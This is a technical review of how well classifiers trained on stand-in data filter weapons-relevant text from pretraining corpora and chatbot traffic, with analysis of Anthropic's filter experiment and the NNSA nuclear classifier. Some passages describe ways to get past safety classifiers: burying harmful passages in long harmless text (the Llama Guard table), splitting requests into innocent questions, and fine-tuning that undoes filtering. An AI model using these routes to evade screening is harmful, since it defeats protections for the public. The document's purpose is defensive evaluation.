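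Their rule of removing a whole document for one high-scoring chunk makes false alarms more likely for long documents. A 130,000-token book fills 16 chunks. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the book would have about a 15% chance of removal. Averaging the scores instead would let a dangerous page go undetected in a long harmless document, so the rule is sensible for a filter meant to avoid misses. The average first-phase document was only about 1,200 tokens, so most documents fitted in one chunk. But the share of tokens removed may differ from the share of documents removed, and a builder should check both.

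Chen and colleagues pretrained models on data filtered at different thresholds and chose 0.939, which lowered the score on WMDP, itself a stand-in, without a significant drop on their other tests. This method avoids having to interpret the filter's scores and measures something closer to what a developer cares about, but it takes a lot of compute because each threshold needs its own pretraining run. Picking the best of several noisy results also tends to overstate how well the chosen threshold works, and their mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. A fresh run at the chosen threshold, scored on questions that weren't used to choose it, would be a useful check.

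Maximising F1, as Rathi and Radford did in their main experiments, is reasonable for comparing filters on a harmless topic like medicine. They used held-out pages from the kind of corpus they were filtering, so the share of medical text was realistic. It is a bad rule for a rare hazard. Compare two thresholds for the invented corpus:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
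| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| F1 in the corpus | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The lower threshold has the better F1 on the balanced set, but the higher threshold has a much better F1 in the corpus, even though it misses ten times as many hazardous documents.

*DETER* reports that even for medicine, the F1 threshold would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. It also cites earlier evidence that a model quickly gets better at the unwanted subject when even a few such documents slip through. The experiment therefore used the 20% budget. Rathi and Radford also tried lower thresholds and found that these can make even a weak classifier useful if the model is large enough, though they somewhat weaken the model's other abilities.

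### Choosing a threshold with a removal budget

A builder who has only stand-ins can't calculate the best threshold, because they know neither the share of hazardous documents nor the filter's recall on them. They can instead set a removal budget based on how much text they are willing to lose, say 5% of tokens, then rank the documents by score and remove the highest-scoring ones until they reach it. This works whether or not the scores are calibrated. A second limit on losses in the closest benign fields would be sensible, since a filter could stay within 5% overall and still remove most of the virology text. For a conversation filter, the budget would be a refusal rate on real traffic.

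O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of their documents with little effect on general benchmarks, which suggests that the budget can be fairly generous. A developer who is short of scientific text might need a smaller one.

Experts then review documents on both sides of the threshold. A random sample of everything the filter kept would be nearly useless for finding misses. In the invented corpus, with 95% recall, a reviewer would have to read about 19,000 retained documents to expect to find a single hazardous one. It is more useful to review documents that scored just below the threshold, along with some from genres missing from the stand-in set, whatever their scores. Even if a sample of 200 documents from a band of 4 million contains nothing hazardous, as much as 1.5% of the band, or 60,000 documents, could plausibly be hazardous.

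Reviewing documents that score just above the threshold shows what the filter removes with the last part of its budget. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) describes a review of this kind for a different task, removing training questions that overlap with a test. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removed items that people checked were mistakes. The researchers had committed in advance to a precision of at least 90%, but cautious estimates of precision ranged from 5% to 21% across the thresholds on their main grid, so they chose none of them. The review also shows that small samples are noisy, since the rate of mistaken removals rose from 20% to 25% between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98, when a stricter threshold should have lowered it.

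Fixing the rule before looking at the results is worth copying because it stops a builder from rationalizing a convenient threshold. I would not copy the 90% precision target, because weapons-relevant text is so rare that the target would usually force the threshold too high to catch most of the hazardous documents. A better rule might be to keep lowering the threshold until the budget runs out or fewer than one in 400 newly flagged documents is hazardous, or whatever ratio the builder has chosen.

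When there is reason to doubt that results on the stand-ins will transfer to real hazardous documents, the builder should set the threshold lower than the stand-in test suggests. Real documents that differ from the stand-ins will tend to score lower, and a threshold that just catches 95% of the stand-ins leaves no margin for this. The builder might aim for 99% recall on the stand-ins and accept the extra false alarms. How much this helps depends on how the real documents score. A lower threshold catches a laboratory protocol that scores 0.3, but not a forum post that scores 0.0001 because the classifier has never seen anything like it, or a page with too few listed terms to reach the classifier at all. To catch those, the builder has to change the training set or the keyword list.

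## How well these filters find real hazardous text

Lowering the threshold helps only if real hazardous documents score higher than most harmless ones, and a builder who has only stand-ins can't check whether they do. Apart from tests run with custodians' help, no developer appears to have published the recall of a filter trained on stand-ins and tested on real weapons-relevant text. The evidence on transfer is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from other subjects.

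### What a theorem can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on some people's email and used by somebody new. They proved an upper limit on the filter's error, the share of documents it misclassifies. For a hazard filter, the limit is:

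error on real text ≤ error on stand-ins + mismatch + best joint error

In symbols, with *h* for the filter, S for the stand-in data and T for the real data:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

- **Error on stand-ins**, ε_S(*h*), is the share of stand-in documents that the filter gets wrong.
- **Mismatch**, ½*d*(S, T), depends on pairs of classifiers of the type the builder is using. Any two of them will disagree about some share of the stand-ins and some share of the real documents. The mismatch is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. If two classifiers disagree about 5% of stand-ins and 40% of real documents, the mismatch is at least 35 percentage points.
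- **Best joint error**, λ, belongs to an imaginary classifier of the same type, chosen with full knowledge of both sets so that its two error rates add up to as little as possible. λ is that total.

The proof has three steps. On real text, the filter's error is at most the imaginary classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on stand-ins by at most the mismatch. On stand-ins, the two disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these steps gives the limit.

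Suppose the filter misclassifies 3% of stand-ins, the mismatch is 10 points and the best joint error is 2%. The filter then misclassifies at most 3 + 10 + 2 = 15% of real documents. If half of the real documents are hazardous and every mistake is a missed hazardous document, the filter could miss up to 30% of the hazardous ones.

### What a builder can measure without real examples

Builders can measure a filter's error on stand-in data with a held-out test set. Ben-David and colleagues show that the mismatch between stand-in and real data can be estimated from unlabelled samples of both. This is easy for a spam filter because the new user's inbox provides the real samples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes only the remaining term, which reflects the inherent difficulty of the transfer problem, as "nonestimable".

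Builders of hazard filters have plenty of unlabelled web pages, but they can learn almost nothing about misses from a limit on the error across the whole web. If 0.1% of pages are hazardous, a filter that flags nothing misses all of them and still has an error of only 0.1%. To learn about misses, builders need a real set with a large share of hazardous documents, and they have no such documents. They would need real hazardous documents to estimate the mismatch, and real documents with expert labels to estimate the best joint error.

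For adjacent science, the best joint error (the lowest total error one classifier can achieve on the stand-in and real sets) is probably high, because the builder labels lawful papers "flag". For example, virology reviews might make up 20% of the stand-in set, where they are labeled "flag", and 10% of the real set, where an expert would call them harmless. A classifier that flags the reviews gets 10% of the real set wrong, and one that passes them gets 20% of the stand-in set wrong. Any classifier that treats the reviews alike therefore has a joint error of at least 10%, and collecting more stand-ins won't lower that minimum. Generated text can avoid this conflict if its labels follow the experts' definition of harm.

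Even with real examples, the limit might be too loose to use. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that the best joint error is usually intractable to compute and often makes the limit very conservative. The paper proposes an alternative that replaces this term with the distance between the correct labelling rules for the two kinds of data, which an expert would still have to supply.

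Estimating the mismatch from samples also adds a margin for sampling error:

4 × √[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) ÷ *m*]

Here *m* is the number of documents from each set, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and *v* measures how flexible the classifier is. For a weighted sum of the 6,178 keywords that O'Brien and colleagues extracted from WMDP papers, *v* would be 6,179. With a million documents from each set, the margin alone is about 1.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. A neural network is usually far more flexible, so its margin would be even larger.

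Experiments with images show that a good score on stand-in data does not guarantee a good score on real data. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a classifier could tell synthetic images from real ones with very high confidence, even though the synthetic images were made to match the real ones in content. In the theorem, this corresponds to a mismatch near its maximum. The researchers then trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. This classifier did poorly on real images, and comparing models by their synthetic scores would not have revealed the problem.

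A filter can still work when the theorem's guarantee is useless, because the theorem covers every classifier of a given type, including perverse ones. If all the stand-ins were in capitals and all the real documents in lower case, the mismatch could be as large as possible, yet a filter that ignored capitalization might transfer perfectly. The Belgian model trained on synthetic hospital notes found 96.1% of the identifying text in real ones.

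A few labelled real examples would help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture that weights real examples by α and stand-ins by 1 − α. The penalty for the mismatch and the joint error is proportional to 1 − α, so equal weights halve it. But giving a small real sample a large weight increases random error.

### Anthropic's pretraining experiment

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the clearest public case of a stand-in test and a more realistic test giving different answers. Their aim was to remove CBRN knowledge from Anthropic's pretraining data, and they compared several kinds of filter:

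- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, using the constitution method
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules
- a pair of models, one of them exposed to harmful CBRN text, which flagged a document if the exposed model found it much easier to predict
- a simple classifier based on words and word pairs
- a list of worrying names, scored by how densely they appeared in a document

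They tested every filter except the list of names on model-written answers to WMDP and MMLU questions. The prompted classifier narrowly beat the small fine-tuned model, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94. This comparison may have favoured the prompted classifier, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and judged them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They tried the small model alone, with the list of names in parallel, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. For each filter, they pretrained one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. They drew replacement documents from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

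They scored each filter by how much of the model's WMDP knowledge survived it, after allowing for the 25% that guessing would get:

knowledge kept = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. With the prompted classifier added, the WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. The researchers therefore chose the small model alone. At their selected threshold, it cut WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which leaves 67% of the original margin above random guessing. They reported no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, natural science or MMLU.

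A one-third reduction is real but modest. If a model guesses whenever it hasn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Both accuracies have an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction is probably between 22% and 44%. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering removed a third to a half of the above-chance score on the robust WMDP questions and nearly all of it on the cloze version.

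Chen and colleagues also read samples of what their filter had flagged and found that the samples matched what they meant to remove. This is good evidence about the filter's precision but little evidence about its recall, because flagged samples don't include the hazardous documents the filter missed.

### Why the second step failed

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in their test. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn from labelled examples. Both ideas are plausible, but the result could have a simpler explanation.

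The prompted classifier may have let too much through. It presumably classified only the documents the small model had flagged, so it could only return documents to the training data. If it returned nearly all of them, the filtered and unfiltered data would have been almost the same, and the models trained on them would have scored about the same apart from noise. With uncertainties like those of the final filter, chance could move the "knowledge kept" score by about 13% in either direction, so a slight rise is consistent with a filter that had no effect.

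This would explain how the filter failed but not why the prompted classifier cleared so much. Distribution shift is one possible reason. In the test, each harmful document was a direct answer to a question about a worrying subject. In the corpus, the same fact might take up one sentence of a long review article, and the classifier could reasonably clear the article.

Another possibility is that the prompted classifier judged documents correctly and WMDP is a poor measure of hazard filtering. WMDP's questions deliberately cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge. A filter that removed only truly dangerous documents would leave most of that material in place, so the WMDP score would hardly change. The two-step filter could then be the better hazard filter despite its worse result. Its high F1 is evidence against this explanation, because it readily labelled answers to WMDP questions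 as harmful. But those answers came from a helpful-only model responding to isolated questions, and the classifier may have treated the same facts differently in a published paper.

The original ranking may also not have meant much. A gap of 0.02 in F1 could disappear with a different sample of questions.

A fairly small follow-up study could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could count the documents each filter removed and compare the filters when they remove the same number. If the two-step filter still did worse, an expert could read a few hundred documents the small model had flagged and the prompted classifier had cleared. Clearly dangerous documents in that sample would mean the prompted classifier had failed on real text. If the sample were ordinary science that happened to answer WMDP questions, the problem would mainly be the exam.

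### When one collection supplies the filter and the exam

The circularity problem is greater in the work by O'Brien and colleagues, because WMDP supplied both the papers used to train the filter and the test questions. The results show that their filter removes WMDP knowledge, but not whether it also removes hazardous knowledge outside WMDP.

Two filters could both remove every paper resembling the WMDP collection, while only one also catches forum posts with working instructions for a weapon. That difference matters most to a developer, but models trained on the two filtered corpora would get the same WMDP score if none of the questions required information found only in those posts.

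O'Brien and colleagues describe their target as "proxy" knowledge and say that they used WMDP performance instead of trying to define the boundary of acceptable behaviour. They also note that multiple-choice questions test facts and don't measure biorisk capabilities directly, because those may depend on skills such as interpreting images or using tools.

They also attacked the filtered models by training them on about 305 million tokens of text from the WMDP papers. Here the overlap makes the test harder for the defence, because the attacker's text closely matches the exam. An attacker who had to find their own material might do worse.

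The best reply to the circularity objection is that a model needs the knowledge WMDP tests before it can be dangerous. Experts chose the questions because they cover knowledge that is a step toward dangerous capabilities. If a model doesn't understand how researchers modify viruses, it may gain little from a stray protocol in its training data. On this view, the filter doesn't have to catch every dangerous document, as long as it removes the background needed to use them.

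That reply is somewhat persuasive, but one of the experiments weakens it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, despite lacking the background knowledge. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result doesn't show that a model without that background could follow a long protocol or work out why a step had failed. Background knowledge would matter more for those tasks.

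Anthropic's experiment is better evidence against the objection. Chen and colleagues used a classifier trained by the constitution method, which starts from written rules, and it still lowered the WMDP score. A filter built from one stand-in therefore removed some of the knowledge covered by another. However, the reduction was only a third, and the two stand-ins weren't fully independent because the researchers used WMDP results to choose the filter and the threshold.

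The experiments on harmless topics have a similar problem. In *DETER*, the classifier that selects medical documents for removal also sorts the held-out web pages into "medical" and "general". If it fails to recognise some kind of medical page, such as patients' forum posts, those pages stay in the training data and also count as general text in the test, so they don't affect the medical score. *DETER* partly avoids this by adding tests that don't depend on the classifier, including PubMed articles and medical exam questions. In the billion-parameter model, filtering raised the loss on correct medical answers (a measure of how unlikely the model found them) by 1.27, compared with 0.03 for general questions, so the filter had removed medical knowledge by this independent measure too.

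Builders of hazard filters could reduce the circularity without handling more dangerous text. They could leave all papers on one subject, such as viral vectors, out of the filter's training set and test the language model on that subject. They could do the same with a genre, or test on questions written by a group that never saw the training papers. A filter that failed on a new harmless subject would be unlikely to do better on a new dangerous one. Success would be more encouraging than the existing results, but it would still only show that the filter transfers from one stand-in to another.

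### Tests that use real harmful text

Some evidence suggests that rewriting real harmful text makes little difference to whether a classifier labels it harmful. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots would translate, summarise or extend harmful text that a user gave them. Most of their tests used model-written text, so they checked whether real text would give different results. They took 200 posts from the message board 4chan that OpenAI's Moderation API, a free classifier of harmful content, had labelled harmful. Uncensored models then rewrote the posts, and the API still labelled 184 of the rewrites harmful.

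The researchers gave nine chatbots the 184 real posts and their rewrites, and counted how many of nine harmless tasks led to a harmful response. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.27 of the nine tasks for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewrites, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.18 and 3.10. Each chatbot's two averages were within 3% of each other, and the researchers found no significant differences.

This is decent evidence that rewritten posts can replace real ones in a study of chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about filters, because the researchers dropped the 16 rewrites that the API no longer flagged. Those 16 are the most informative cases for a filter builder. Either the rewriting made the posts harmless, or they were still harmful and the API missed them. If all 16 were still harmful, the API's recall on rewrites of posts it had already caught would be 92%. The experiment also couldn't include real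 posts that the API had missed.

The subject matter is also very different. A hateful post is harmful because of its attitude and wording, which a rewrite can easily keep, while the harm in a weapons protocol may depend on a few technical details. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as toxicity.

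Chu and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to filters, although a model wrote its harmful text. They put each of 94 hateful passages among three harmless news extracts of 250 to 350 words, then asked chatbots to translate the whole text while a safety classifier screened the input. The figures below show the share of passages that led Qwen3, an open-weight model, to produce a harmful translation despite the classifier.

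| Safety classifier | Passage alone | Among news extracts | Among news extracts, screened in 300-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Only the text around the harmful words changed between columns. Llama Guard 2 would have scored perfectly on a test of isolated passages, yet it missed nearly all of them in a longer text. Pretraining filters face the same problem, because a stand-in is usually entirely about the hazard, while a real web page may contain one dangerous paragraph. The classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 words, so harmless text can dilute a dangerous passage much more than it could in a 300-word piece. A builder could test for this by inserting stand-in passages into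 long ordinary documents. The Moderation API's results suggest that some classifiers still detect harmful passages well when they are surrounded by harmless text.

Audits of real web text usually check only what a filter has flagged. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports such an audit of a general safety classifier that labelled 4.7% of documents harmful. Of 975 documents rated severe, a second round of annotation confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. Of 1,000 documents with middling scores, the second round found only three to be severe. This suggests the classifier rarely underrates the documents it flags, but the audit did not measure how many harmful documents it failed to flag.

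Generated examples may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) took classifiers trained on real images and tested them on about 50 good synthetic images chosen from each of several generators. Every classifier had higher recall on the synthetic images than on matched real ones. In the study by Lee and colleagues, however, existing detectors caught a smaller share of generated trolling than of trolling in human-curated collections. A builder therefore can't estimate a filter's score on real text by subtracting a standard amount from its score on generated text.

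### What a missed document costs

Low recall matters more when a language model learns a lot from the documents the filter misses. Researchers can measure how much a model learns this way on harmless topics, because they know what they left in the training data.

The cleanest experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* tried to stop a small model from learning Spanish. Shilov and colleagues trained it on children's stories in English and Spanish and simulated a filter that missed a chosen share of the Spanish ones. The model's Spanish was much better when the filter missed even a few stories than when it missed none.

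The same paper tests a method that tolerates misses better. The researchers reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, let the labelled Spanish stories change only that part, and erase it at the end. Stories that the filter missed also tend to change mostly the reserved part. When the filter missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the missed text. After ordinary filtering, the model learns from all of the missed text. The method also slows the learning of everything else. When the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model needed 5% to 6% more computation to match an ordinary model's general knowledge.

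*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measures how labelling errors affect the filtering of medical text. Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier, which disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, and randomly reversed some of its decisions. Reversing 10% of them would raise its error rate to about 19%. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors mattered less once it was high. Improving recall from 95% to 99% may therefore be worth more than improving it from 60% to 70%.

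Treating a hazard filter's mistakes as random is optimistic. If a filter misses 10% of medical text at random, every branch of medicine loses about 90% of its text. A filter trained on journal papers is more likely to miss a whole genre or subject, so it might leave one branch intact. One complete method could be more useful to someone building a weapon than fragments of many.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a better classifier can overcome poor labels. They trained a small classifier, had it label more text, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the smaller one at judging individual tokens, but consistently worse at judging whole documents. This suggests that a filter trained on document labels from non-experts or weak models is unlikely to overcome the errors in those labels.

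The hazardous text that a filter misses may do more or less harm as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased, up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly, so a large filtered model can be better at it than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from a handful of missed examples.

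*Beyond Data Filtering* gives a reason to expect that larger models will need better filters. It cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, but a filter with fixed recall misses more documents as the training corpus grows. The comparison is imperfect because attackers design poisoned documents to be easy to learn from, which isn't true of ordinary hazardous text.

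### Whether medicine or general biology predicts results for weapons

Medicine and general biology are convenient substitutes because even small models can learn enough about them for researchers to measure a loss. Like weapons knowledge, both also consist largely of facts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses medicine because training models large enough to show dangerous capabilities was too expensive. The models in *Beyond Data Filtering* were also too small to give useful results on WMDP.

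If these topics were good predictors, they should at least agree with one another. One thing several experiments measured is how much further training on the removed subject would undo the filtering:

| Experiment | Topic | Parameters | Further training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*, filtering alone | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Predicted PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model had |
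| *Beyond Data Filtering*, weak filter | Biology on Wikipedia | 254 million | 85 million tokens | Predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model had |
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Still showed substantial resistance on WMDP questions |

The amounts differ by a factor of several thousand, probably not mainly because of the subject matter. In *DETER*, the attacker tried different training settings and kept the ones that needed the least text, while O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed learning rate. The measures also differ. A model that has seen few medical papers might quickly get better at predicting them by picking up the style of journal prose, without learning many of the medical facts it would need to answer questions. A developer who used any one of these numbers to predict how well a weapons filter would hold up could be wrong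 by orders of magnitude.

Weapons knowledge is also much rarer than the stand-in topics. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which says this is probably more than the real share of dangerous material. *DETER* removed a fifth of its corpus. At the same recall, a filter leaves fewer copies of a rarer fact. Suppose a medical fact appears in 10,000 documents and a dangerous detail in 20. A filter with 95% recall leaves, on average, 500 copies of the medical fact and one of the dangerous detail. If the misses are independent, it has a 36% chance of removing every copy of the dangerous detail. At 70% recall, it leaves six copies on average, and the chance of removing them all is below 0.1%.

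The experiments on medicine mostly show what a model learns from hundreds of leftover copies, while a weapons filter's success may depend on what the model learns from one or two. A model might not retain text that appears only once in its training data, which would make filtering more effective for weapons than for medicine. But a classifier will tend to catch either all copies of a forum post or none, because they look alike.

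Benign stand-ins also differ from real hazards in how they can be labeled. Wikipedia's own topic classifier can identify articles about biology, and a PubMed paper is usually about medicine. Whether a text is hazardous depends on whether it would help someone cause harm, so a hazard filter may have to separate two papers on the same virus, which a filter for medicine never has to do.

Comparisons between methods should carry over to real hazardous text better than absolute numbers do. If removing tokens does less collateral damage than removing documents in medicine, the same is probably true in virology, where dangerous passages also appear in useful articles. Tests on medical text can also rule out weak methods with little effort, since a filter that fails on a common, well-labelled subject is unlikely to succeed on a rare and ambiguous one. However, a filter's recall on medical text is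 a poor estimate of its recall on weapons text, which someone with access to the real documents would have to measure directly.

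## Having the holders of real hazardous material test the filter

A custodian can measure a filter's recall on real hazardous text without giving the builder any of it. The builder trains the filter on stand-ins and sends it to the custodian, who runs it on restricted documents and returns only the score. Custodians can also help without running the filter, by describing what it should look for or checking the labels on stand-in examples. This improves the filter's definition of a hazard but doesn't measure how well training on stand-ins transfers to real material.

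The best-documented weapons case is of the weaker kind. The evidence for tests on real material comes from police work on child sexual abuse imagery.

### How Anthropic and a US nuclear agency built a classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile. In April 2024, its staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately attacking it to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

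After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations began work on a classifier for users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and described the process:

1. The agency compiled a list of risk indicators, which distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
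2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples that the agency had supplied.
4. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
5. The agency checked that the classifier's scores matched the labels the prompts should have.
6. Anthropic refined its approach using the agency's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

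Synthetic prompts suited both sides because the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

The agency's most useful contributions were probably the indicators and the label checks. Its experts know which questions lead towards a weapon, while a physicist at an AI company can only guess, and they can mark an innocent-looking question as concerning without explaining why. However, none of the steps Anthropic describes involved running the classifier on classified documents or on real attempts to obtain weapons information.

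### What the nuclear classifier's scores can show

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages imply it. Every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning:

1 − 0.962 = *p* × (1 − 0.948)

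*p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

By this derivation, about 73% of the prompts were concerning. With a little over 300 prompts in total, that means 220 to 230 were concerning and slightly more than 80 were benign. The classifier missed about a dozen of the concerning ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, so they can't support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3/80, or nearly 4%. At a 4% rate, 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations would produce 4,000 false alarms.

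Accounting for sampling error alone, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. A larger uncertainty is whether real requests look like the synthetic ones. Someone seeking weapons information might split the request into several innocuous questions or present it as coursework, whereas Anthropic says its test prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges.

The test also wasn't very independent of the classifier, since the agency's guidance shaped both. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, whereas Anthropic's announcement mentions only testing. The score is probably too high if the same generator produced both sets of prompts, or if the final figures come from prompts that were already used to refine the classifier.

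The 96.2% accuracy is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the share of concerning prompts in the test set. With the same error rates, the classifier would have been 97.4% accurate on a set that was half concerning and 99.9% accurate on one that was 1% concerning. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on the original set.

### The nuclear classifier after deployment

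Anthropic first ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

The WMDP-trained filter made much the same mistake with news about the pandemic. A nuclear agency is well placed to say what a weapons designer would ask, but it has no special knowledge of what the public asks a chatbot during a crisis. To cover those questions, the builder needs harmless conversations from real traffic, or at least generated ones based on current news.

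The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is somewhat better evidence than the synthetic test, because these people weren't writing examples for the classifier. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. Anthropic also reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it gives no false-alarm rate or estimate of misses.

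Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, Khlaaf argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to any claim that the classifier protects secrets, but it is less persuasive if a model can help by explaining and connecting public information, since the classifier could still block those conversations. Outsiders can't judge how much such help Claude gives, though the agency's red-teamers could.

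The partnership's future became uncertain in 2026. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*, Associated Press). The dispute was over military uses of Claude, not the classifier. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither side appears to have published new test results for the classifier since then.

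Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also have agreements for classified testing, under which CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, will test their models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The agreements cover the models' abilities and risks, so a filter would need a separate test. Results may also stay private. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its method, releases nuclear-related material only after experts have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

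### Substitute tasks for detecting abuse imagery

Researchers who build detectors for child sexual abuse imagery usually can't see the images, because the law restricts access to authorised bodies. They train on lawful substitutes, and some have persuaded the police to test the detectors on real images.

Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, call these substitutes "proxy tasks". A proxy task combines a lawful problem related to the real one, such as estimating people's ages, with the practical restrictions of police work, such as modest computers and very few labelled examples. Their protocol has five steps:

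1. Learn from the police what the real material is like and which lawful tasks are related to it.
2. Define the proxy task, including public data for training and testing.
3. Try the best existing methods on it.
4. Design a better method.
5. Have the police test that method on real images, and use the results when choosing the next task.

They tried the protocol on recognising types of room, since investigators use an image's setting as a clue. Their model learned from public photographs how to judge whether two pictures are alike. It then classified each new picture by comparing it with five labelled examples of each room type. Its parameters were never updated on abuse images, so police forces could share the model without leaking anything about those images.

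An agent of the Brazilian Federal Police labelled a sample of 374 images by room. The researchers supplied the code, and the images stayed on police premises. To spare the police extra work, they ran the tests on real images only once, using the model that had done best on public photographs.

| Task | Images tested | Source of the labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of room | Public photographs | Public photographs | 69.3% |
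| Type of room | Police-held | Public photographs | 43.4% |
| Type of room | Police-held | Police-held images | 63.4% |
| Abuse imagery or not | Second police collection | Police-held images | 65.4% |

A builder who had tested only on public photographs would have overestimated the model's accuracy by about 26 points. Using a few real images for comparison closed much of the gap. The difference is large, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the 43.4% is an average with every type of room weighted equally.

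The police had noticed one likely cause from the public photographs alone, telling the researchers that the bedrooms looked like pictures in a magazine. A custodian of weapons documents could likewise tell a builder that the stand-ins are too tidy or too complete, without describing any particular restricted document.

The last row shows that the room in an image is a weak indicator of whether the image is illegal. Half the images in that test were abuse imagery, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model flagged 91% of the abuse images, but also about 60% of the others. Coelho and colleagues expect investigators to combine several such models, and discourage researchers from relying on proxy tasks without testing on real material.

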